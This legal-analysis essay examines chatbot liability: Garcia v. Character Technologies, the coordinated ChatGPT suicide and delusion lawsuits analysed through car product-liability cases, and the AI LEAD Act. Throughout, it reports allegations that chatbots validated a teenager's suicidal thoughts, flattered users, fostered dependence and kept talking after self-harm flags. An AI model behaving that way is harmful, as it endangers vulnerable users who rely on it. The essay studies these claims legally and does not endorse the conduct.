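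Neither opinion settles the question for chatbots. Posner's reader may argue with a character, but the character's next line is already printed, and a book with branching plots has only the branches its author wrote. Scalia's reasoning establishes that a work doesn't lose protection because its audience participates, but he had no reason to consider how a chatbot responds to its user. *Brown* also concerned a ban on sales to every minor in the state, whereas Garcia sought compensation for one death.

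Scalia's demand for evidence carries over more easily, and the experiments help Garcia only moderately. Conversation with a chatbot usually changed opinions more than a written message did, but a judge could reasonably call that a difference of degree. None of the experiments, however, tested the situation in this case, where a distressed 14-year-old used a chatbot for ten months.

### What Conway decided

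Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve, and she thought the company was in a similar position.

But she was not persuaded that the users' right covered this material. The company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. It had listed media that chatbots resemble, but she thought the question was *how* chatbots resemble them. The Supreme Court had protected video games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. It had protected social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because selecting and arranging posts is itself expressive. The judges in the Buick case had also been divided over how the things being compared were alike.

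For chatbots, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI moderator work out which posts are hateful. Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation, so Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

The ruling left open whether the outputs are protected speech. The company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence about how its model worked. Garcia's lawyers overstated the ruling when they announced, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), that the outputs "are not protected speech".

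On product liability, Conway separated the app from the ideas in it. She accepted the older rule that ideas, words and images are not products. But Garcia had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from those defects.

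Conway's order departs furthest from the media cases on negligence. She rejected the theory that controlling the app gave the company a duty, because Florida's cases on preventing suicide require custody of the person, such as a hospital has over a patient. But Florida also recognizes a duty whenever someone creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and she held that releasing the app met that test. The courts in *Winter* and *McCollum* had considered how a duty would affect free expression when deciding whether to impose one, but she did not discuss expression in this part of her order.

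She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the rest proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for what others build with it.

### The case for treating chatbots as media

Tone, who writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues that the old rules cover most of what people do with chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a leaky roof or which chemicals will clean a bathroom wants general information, as the readers of the mushroom guide did. If developers must pay whenever such information leads to injury, they will stop their chatbots from answering, starting with the most practical questions, because the answers have real-world consequences.

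This chilling effect may be stronger for AI than for newspapers. Developers cannot read billions of replies the way an editor can read each sentence before printing it, so they would have to use crude tools, such as blocking whole subjects. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit costs money, and Tone cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

He also argues that the purpose of product liability does not fit words. A driver cannot inspect an accelerator pedal before it sticks, so the law puts the cost on the manufacturer, who can prevent the defect or insure against it. But a reader can weigh an idea and reject it, and a speaker can hardly foresee everything people will do with what he says.

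Tone concedes that a chatbot, unlike a book, holds a conversation, so he also compares its output to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the taunts gave his widow no claim, because "an adult in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide for himself whether to jump. Tone concludes that the law should protect a chatbot's output if it would protect the same output in a book or from a stranger.

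A California case against Netflix supports his suspicion of claims about design. The family of a girl who died by suicide sued over *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. They blamed the lack of a warning and the recommendation algorithm, which they said had used her data to target her. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, replied, "Without the content, there would be no claim." In 2023 the same judge let product claims over certain functions of social media apps go ahead, so she evidently thinks some design claims pass that test.

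Tone accepts that the comparison weakens when a chatbot coaches a user through an unlawful act, a problem that the Florida State University shooting raises. Tone also accepts that the comparison may not apply to AI agents that act instead of speaking.

### No author, one reader, ten months

Garcia's supporters first replied that nobody had chosen the chatbot's words. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, described the technology to Bloomberg Government as "purely a process of statistical correlation".

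This is their weakest reply. Goldman answers that stringing words together is speech, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. Readers also have an interest in what they read, whoever or whatever produced it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could require every chatbot to say that there are only two genders. The reply about authorship also goes too far, because it would remove protection from a recipe as well as from a sexual message to a child. The law professor Mary Anne Franks offers a narrower argument by pointing out that output can be speech and still fall outside the First Amendment, as threats and incitement do.

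A better reply is that a chatbot responds to one person. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution objects that great literature is also emotionally manipulative, and that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide. But Shakespeare did not know who would be in the audience. The *McCollum* court gave weight to this difference, noting that Osbourne had not urged on particular listeners. Other judges have given it less. An Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, and wrote that "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging. It thought protection should be strongest when expression has the most impact. Goldman criticizes Conway for not discussing that decision.

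The strongest reply is that a publisher sells a book once and learns nothing about the reader, whereas Character.AI kept answering Sewell for ten months, and the software received each message in which he described his despair. Tone says that a developer with so many users cannot reasonably track what each of them is going through. No employee could, but software can check messages automatically, and Peart and colleagues found that some 2026 models responded appropriately in most conversations even when the signs of distress were scattered. That suggests the task is feasible now, but it doesn't show what a small company could have done in 2023, which a jury would have had to decide.

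The comparison with a stranger is also weak because strangers do not usually talk to someone every day for ten months, profess love and collect a monthly fee. In *Yania*, the taunter was not liable because his listener was a competent adult. The judges said that taunting a young child or a mentally impaired person might be different, and Sewell, though not a young child, was a minor with a diagnosed mood disorder. Tone's test has a related flaw, because judging an output by whether it would be lawful in a book ignores the history that gave the output its meaning.

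### One exchange, with and without the words

Goldman calls the line between defects in an app and ideas within it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Sewell's last exchange is a good test of Goldman's objection.

A 14-year-old could open an account, and that missing age check is easy to describe without quoting anyone. The harm is not easy to describe that way, since the check matters only because of what the characters went on to say. An app that gave children train times without checking their ages would have hurt nobody. A setting that excludes indecent content refers to content by definition. The human mannerisms are mixed, since the "typing" ellipsis is part of the interface but a character needs words to insist that it is real. A reporting mechanism also depends on words, both the user's and the chatbot's, because something has to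 recognize what a boy means when he talks about coming home.

Conway relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product after one of its drivers struck someone. That case was much easier because the injured man said the app had distracted the driver, and the crash can be explained without considering any ideas on the screen.

So Goldman is right that no one can explain Sewell's death, as Garcia alleges it, without the words, but the words alone don't explain it either. In a novel, "please do my sweet king" would be a line from a love scene. It contains no argument for suicide that a reader could weigh and reject. If it was dangerous, that was because it answered Sewell and because of everything he had typed before. Gonzalez Rogers could say that without the content there would be no claim against Netflix, and Garcia could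 say just as truly that without the app's design she would have no claim. When the content and the design are both necessary, asking which one caused the harm cannot decide the case.

A more useful question is what the company would have had to change. It could have interrupted the role-play and offered a crisis line when a user hinted at suicide, or limited how long a minor could talk to one character. Those changes would leave every idea available to other users. A ban on any character mentioning death would keep some ideas from them, and would deserve the suspicion that courts showed in *Watters* and *McCollum*. This question resembles the search for a reasonable alternative design, which is central to the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

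The First Amendment would still matter. Goldman argues that the design of an app is part of its developer's expression, and a court that required a crisis message would be requiring speech. He also argued in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument weeks later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but the decision concerned only sexual material.

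### Section 230

An internet company sued over its users' posts normally invokes Section 230. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's message, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards to remove bad material. Under Section 230, a court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

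That definition is a problem for chatbot developers. A message board carries a libel that a user wrote, but a chatbot's reply comes from the developer's own model, so the developer looks at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he said that an AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select or digest other people's content.

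A developer could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts. This argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but weaker when it writes a sentence that appears in no source. Character.AI could make the argument more strongly than most companies because its users invented many of the characters. But Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

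The free-speech defence is also hard to combine with Section 230. The statute protects a company only from liability for what someone else said, so a company that calls the output its own expression weakens its claim to that protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok, holding that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore outside the statute. The argument from users' rights avoids the conflict because the company can make it without saying who the speaker is.

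According to Bloomberg Government, no company had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases as of October 2025, but lawyers expect companies to raise it as a defence. Rinkerman notes that the complaint over the Florida State University shooting already includes arguments against it.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and later rulings

In federal court, a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case ends. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, and FIRE filed a brief in support. Conway denied the request in July 2025.

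Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google before any appeal, according to a filing of 7 January 2026. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Conway's court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her order therefore remains one trial judge's decision on untested allegations, and other judges may follow it but are not bound by it.

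Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* links the filing partly to the lawsuits. Jason Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was also still burning large amounts of cash. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but it shows that a family with a strong claim may find little money left to collect.

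Later rulings in other cases have touched on parts of Conway's reasoning. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI generated. Starbuck's suit doesn't depend on the distinction between an app and its ideas, because defamation is a claim about words, and the First Amendment has always allowed some such claims.

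The following month, in a case closer to *Garcia*, a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law that bars social media companies from using algorithmic feeds for children without their parents' consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech. The ruling supports the doubt Conway took from Barrett, but a chatbot generates its own text instead of selecting posts that people wrote, as a feed does.

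The question Conway left open has since come up in another Florida case. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting told a federal court there that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

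## Cars: the ChatGPT injury lawsuits

The families suing OpenAI in California rely mainly on product liability, which American courts developed partly through car accident cases. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Courthouse News reports their claim that ChatGPT went from helping Adam with homework to acting as his "suicide coach". They wrote that it was "functioning exactly as designed: to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". They are therefore alleging a design defect, which is present in every copy of a product, rather than a manufacturing defect, such as a badly welded wheel on a single car.

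### The Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for strict product liability and negligence, with both claims covering ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. They also sued for wrongful death and unfair business practices. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes, they contrast ChatGPT with "a trusted human" who might have responded with concern and encouraged Adam to get professional help. Even this product claim therefore depends partly on a comparison with a person, since nobody expects a car to notice that its driver is in despair.

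OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also blamed his misuse of the product, since its terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited use for self-harm.

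OpenAI can present the 100 referrals as a safeguard that worked, while the Raines can reply that the system detected danger each time and could have intervened more strongly. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that the conversations continued anyway.

### Thirty-three coordinated cases

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Of the first eight cases, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in the other three survived and say that ChatGPT caused their delusions. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege the same defects in each: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, pressure to keep talking, and availability at any hour.

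In another case, the victim may never have used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product that "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother". Car law helps the estate on one point. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's highest court let bystanders sue the maker of a defective car, reasoning that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the car.

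In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) so that one judge could manage them before trial. In papers filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs relied directly on car law. They cited a dispute over Ford transmissions in which an appeals court favoured coordinating hundreds of claims even though every car had its own repair history. They argued that conversations with ChatGPT also differ, but the product and its maker are the same. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it.

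The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remains a central question. The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy. A separate federal suit over the Soelberg deaths is going ahead. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it because the state cases will not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

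*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after a similar one from Florida in June. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. A state suing over deceptive statements usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

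### The crash the carmaker did not cause

American courts once disagreed about whether carmakers had to design cars to protect people in crashes. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that they did not, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. The judges noted that carmakers also know some cars will end up in water, but nobody expects them to equip cars with pontoons.

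Another federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column into his head. The column had not caused the collision, but the court reasoned that crashes are a foreseeable part of driving, whoever causes them, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The carmaker owes compensation only for harm beyond what the driver would have suffered in a reasonably designed car. Lawyers call this principle crashworthiness. California's highest court took the same view of foreseeable accidents in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972), after a crash sent loose bread trays into a delivery driver's back.

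The Raines' best reply to OpenAI's point about Adam's history comes from *Larsen*. His earlier suicidal thoughts are like the collision in that case, because OpenAI did not cause them but could foresee that some users would have them. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users had conversations showing possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

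The principle is harder to apply to the damages. A jury can decide that a crash would have broken Larsen's arm anyway and that the steering column added the head injury, but it can't divide a death that way. So the Raines have to show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been better designed.

A company isn't always liable for harm it could foresee. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-call app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple, which held a patent on technology for locking drivers out of the app, should have used it. A California appeals court held that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote to make Apple liable. OpenAI could compare itself to Apple, but ChatGPT allegedly discussed with Adam the act that killed him, while Apple's app only distracted the driver.

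### Failing brakes and ordinary expectations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Advocates of stricter liability compare such statements to a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail. People would want the brakes fixed, and few would think the announcement made the car acceptable.

The comparison with cars is fair when it comes to the law on warnings, because a warning does not generally excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out. It is less fair when it comes to defining failure, because an engineer can measure a car's stopping distance, but even mental health workers may disagree about the right reply to a despairing teenager.

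California has two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which falling lumber hit a man as he fled a tipping high-lift loader. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines use the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

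A later car case restricts that test. In a collision, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose, pushed the floor inwards and crushed her ankles. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court said that ordinary drivers know a car should not lose its brakes as it leaves the dealership, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision. In cases of the second kind, a jury must weigh the design's risks and benefits instead. The same distinction probably applies to ChatGPT. Most people would expect a chatbot not to help a child plan his suicide, but they have no settled expectation about how often it should disagree with a sad user or when it should stop talking to one.

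### A safeguard in numbers

The risk-benefit test compares the product with a safer version. For ChatGPT, that version might include a safeguard that ends a conversation, or hands it to a trained person, when it detects signs of crisis. The figures below are invented.

| Invented assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations with a user in real crisis | 1,000 |
| Deaths or serious injuries among them without the safeguard | 10 |
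| Share of crises the safeguard detects | 80% |
| Share of other conversations it interrupts by mistake | 1% |
| Share of the detected deaths and injuries it prevents | 25% |
| Value of preventing one death or serious injury | $10 million |
| Cost to the user of one mistaken interruption | $50 |
| Cost of running the safeguard | $1 million |

On these assumptions, the safeguard detects eight of the ten worst cases and prevents two of them, a benefit of $20 million. It also interrupts 9,990 other conversations, which costs users about $500,000. Running costs bring the total cost to about $1.5 million. More than nine in ten interruptions are mistakes, yet the benefit is about 13 times the cost. To break even, the safeguard would need to prevent only 2 per cent of the worst cases it detected.

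Some of the 9,990 people mistakenly interrupted may be lonely or grieving but not in danger, and abruptly ending the conversation could make them feel worse. If one in 5,000 of these interruptions leads to a death or serious injury, the safeguard causes about two and prevents two. At a higher rate, it would cause more than it prevents. Offering a crisis line while continuing the conversation would probably do less harm than ending it, but might also prevent fewer deaths and injuries. The experiments on persuasion and flattery do not measure either effect.

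This uncertainty matters because one side has to bear the burden of proof. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, under *Barker*, once a plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody knows how many people an interruption would hurt, the uncertainty counts against OpenAI there and would often count against the family elsewhere.

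Companies that weigh the cost of a safeguard against the cost of injuries risk punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, after evidence that Ford had known of inexpensive ways to protect the car's fuel tank. The jury had awarded $125 million, but the trial judge reduced it. A jury may react similarly if an internal document shows that OpenAI rejected an inexpensive safeguard because it interrupted too many profitable conversations.

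### Repeating the crash

American regulators crash new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour with instrumented dummies inside. An engineer who believes a different steering column would have protected Larsen can fit one and repeat the crash. Nobody can do quite the same with Adam's conversations, because ChatGPT's replies depend partly on chance and, more seriously, because Adam was responding to what ChatGPT had written. If a safer version had answered differently on the first evening, he might have written something else on the second, and his real messages would no longer fit the conversation.

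Adam Raine's own words are also part of the cause. In principle, product law can account for a user's contribution. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver who had been drinking and had not fastened his harness died when he was thrown from his Opel, allegedly because of a badly designed door latch. California's highest court let juries reduce compensation by the driver's share of the fault. The latch had no influence on his drinking, but the Raines say that ChatGPT encouraged the thoughts that Adam then typed back to it. If they are right, his share of the fault is hard to separate from the chatbot's.

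This objection, which depends on responsiveness, is stronger than the common complaint that nobody understands how language models work. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a model chooses certain words. The article suggests that design-defect analysis may fit poorly because no line of code produced the harmful sentence. But a jury doesn't need to know why ChatGPT wrote a sentence to decide that separate monitoring software should have interrupted the conversation.

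Real crashes do not repeat exactly either. Carmakers test a few representative collisions, and developers can do something similar with simulated conversations, as Peart and colleagues and *SAFE-Teen* did. Testers could run each scenario many times with and without a safeguard, compare how often the chatbot responds badly, and use ordinary statistics to account for chance. A fair test of the Raines' claim would need the early 2025 version of GPT-4o with its safeguards at the time, which the families would depend on OpenAI to supply.

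These tests can show what a safer chatbot would have written, but not what Adam would have done next. Car safety researchers calibrated their dummies against injuries to real human bodies, including cadavers, but simulated teenagers have not been similarly calibrated against the despair of real ones. The tests are therefore good evidence of a defect but much weaker evidence of causation. To prove causation, the families will need the chat logs, psychiatric experts and people who knew the user.

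The families' lawyers also try to make the defect easier to isolate by attributing it to ChatGPT's features rather than to particular sentences it wrote. OpenAI can change memory, tone, flattery and prompts to continue for all users at once, and an engineer can switch off each one and repeat the tests. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the suits, says such features let ChatGPT exploit users' vulnerabilities and make them dependent. Experiments have found that flattery makes people surer they are right, which supports the claim about tone. Experiments on personalization found small or uncertain effects, but they tested political arguments, and a chatbot that remembers months of a user's despair may affect that user differently. Availability at any hour is the least convincing of the alleged defects, since crisis lines are also open all night.

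### Product or service

The families can use *Barker* only if ChatGPT is a product. American courts generally apply strict product liability to goods and negligence to services, so a patient can sue a surgeon for negligence but not under strict product liability. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". Futurism explains that technology companies would rather be seen as similar to electricity or the internet than to cars or nonstick frying pans. However, a California appeals court held in 1985 that electricity is a product.

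OpenAI's strongest precedent comes from lawsuits over social media. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered claims that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children. She held that the platforms were not products, and compared applying product liability to them to forcing a "four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole. She reasoned that users want different things from the platforms (a child might want puppy videos, a business might want customers), so there was no "static product" whose expected performance a jury could judge. The platforms also resembled services because they had a direct relationship with users and adapted to their preferences.

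Her reasoning fits ChatGPT at least as well. People use it for recipes, computer code, tax questions and companionship, and it adapts to each user more than a video feed does. ChatGPT is the clearest case in which interactivity could make the comparison with a car fail.

Kuhl nevertheless let an ordinary negligence claim proceed. California's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and she saw no reason to exempt companies in how they run their platforms. She compared the companies to a scooter-rental firm whose badly parked scooter had tripped a pedestrian. In March 2026 the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which went to trial under her ruling, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

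The verdict suggests that OpenAI could win the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product and still lose at trial. Kuhl, however, dismissed the negligence claims that relied on product-liability principles and kept only the general one. The first ChatGPT suits also plead negligence as "design defect" and "failure to warn", so a judge who followed her might require the families to rewrite those claims. She also distinguished the platforms' features from the material that other people post. OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, which weakens a Section 230 defence but makes the free-speech defence harder for the families to avoid.

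Schulman does not have to follow Kuhl, because a written trial-court ruling in California has "no precedential value", as the judge in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023) noted. Other judges have disagreed with Kuhl. The federal judge handling parallel social media cases asked whether each feature resembled a product, and let claims over features such as weak parental controls continue. In *Neville v. Snap*, another Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat. In *Garcia*, Conway similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas in it. Legislators could also settle the question by declaring AI a product.

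Morgan Mitruka defends that position in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. She argues that product liability arose because mass production separated makers from buyers, who could no longer judge the goods for themselves. A hammer remains a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and an app remains one even though every user sees something different. Her reasoning answers Kuhl's point about varied uses fairly well. It is weaker on adaptation, because a hammer, unlike a chatbot, doesn't change its behaviour to suit its user. But the adaptive software is still mass-produced, and no employee tailors it to each user as a surgeon tailors an operation to a patient.

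OpenAI would still have duties if ChatGPT were called a service. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a suit filed in March 2026 after someone used ChatGPT to litigate without a lawyer. The plaintiff, an insurer, accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, which treats the company as a provider of professional services. OpenAI may therefore avoid being compared to carmakers but be compared to lawyers or therapists instead.

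The families must prove causation under either legal category. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors in the next California cases should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. OpenAI's account of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raises the same problem of other possible causes.

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service would, however, affect what jurors hear about later improvements. California courts normally exclude evidence of such improvements when it is offered to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about the gearbox of an off-road vehicle, the California Supreme Court held that this exclusion does not apply to strict product liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after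 the Raines sued. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines' lawyers could present those controls as evidence that a safer design was possible. If it is a service, the judge would probably exclude that evidence unless OpenAI denied that such controls had been feasible.

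## Defective products: the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive

A legislature can settle whether ChatGPT is a product by declaring AI to be one. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2937), would do this and create a federal right to sue. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) does it too, replacing product liability rules from 1985, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws to comply. Judges would still have to decide whether a sentence written by a chatbot can count as a defect, and when a chatbot that changes every few weeks became defective.

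### Four claims against a developer

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. The bill's first finding is that AI systems "are products that shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that helps people predict or decide something, so a spreadsheet might qualify.

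A developer would be liable to a claimant who proves any one of these claims on the balance of probabilities:

- Careless design: the developer failed to take reasonable care over the system's design, and this caused the harm.
- Careless warnings: the developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- Broken promise: the system did not match a specific statement the developer had made about it, and the mismatch caused the harm.
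- Dangerous defect: the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, and the defect caused the harm. Liability is strict.

For careless design, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term that the bill does not expressly define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. The strict liability claim does not require an alternative design. A lawyer could therefore call a flattering chatbot unreasonably dangerous and try to avoid proving either carelessness or a better design. A court might reject this approach because it would leave the careless-design claim with little purpose, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

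A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise the court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request.

These rules suit a shop that resells a product unchanged better than a company that writes a chatbot's instructions. If a companion app company tells a licensed model to play a devoted lover, and the model's developer intended such uses, the company has not "substantially modified" the model. A claimant would have to argue that the app is itself an AI system and that the company is its developer, which the bill's broad definitions probably allow.

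The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. A claimant need not be the user, so the neighbour whom a deluded man attacks could sue. A company could not sue on its own behalf, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. Developers and deployers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections, so Californians could probably still rely on *Barker*'s rule on the burden of proof.

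### Wording made for goods

Much of the bill's wording predates the technology it covers. Leake & Andersson trace part of it to the *Product Liability Act*, a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for mostly conservative state legislators. ALEC defines a product as an object, substance, mixture or raw material in a gaseous, liquid or solid state. The Senate drafters replaced that definition but kept many of the surrounding provisions.

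The Senate version adapts ALEC's definition of "design". ALEC's version refers to a product's "physical and material characteristics" and the usual result of its manufacturing process. The Senate version drops "physical", replaces manufacturing with development, and adds the choice of training data, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Including unexpected behaviours makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody designed what its model did. However, the text still describes these behaviours as part of the "usual result" of development, so a developer could argue that a rare response is not a usual result.

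The drafters also shortened ALEC's "formulation or content" to "formulation". They may have removed "content" to fit the bill's sixth finding, that the bill sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but the sponsors' summaries do not explain the edit.

Other passages come from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of case law. The strict liability clause closely follows the 1965 edition, including its rule that a seller can be liable despite taking "all possible care", and the test for an alternative design follows the 1998 edition. The drafters took rules written for goods and changed the nouns, so the influence of the product analogy is unusually well documented.

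The politicians' comparisons are weaker evidence. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why the law should treat AI differently from a defective toy car that injures a child. Supporters also cite car brakes, aspirin and pharmaceuticals. The press release accompanied a finished bill, so these comparisons may have been used to promote the rules rather than to choose them.

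The Senate bill differs most from ALEC's model in the harms it covers. The model allows compensation for emotional harm only alongside a physical injury, and it excludes commercial loss. The bill removes the first restriction and adds financial and reputational injury, as well as "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A toy car cannot distort behaviour in this sense, so the drafters must have been thinking of persuasion or something close to it.

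### The bill's prospects

AIP's tracker page, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four co-sponsors for S. 2937 (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) and no action since its introduction in 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and any revival will need a new lead sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

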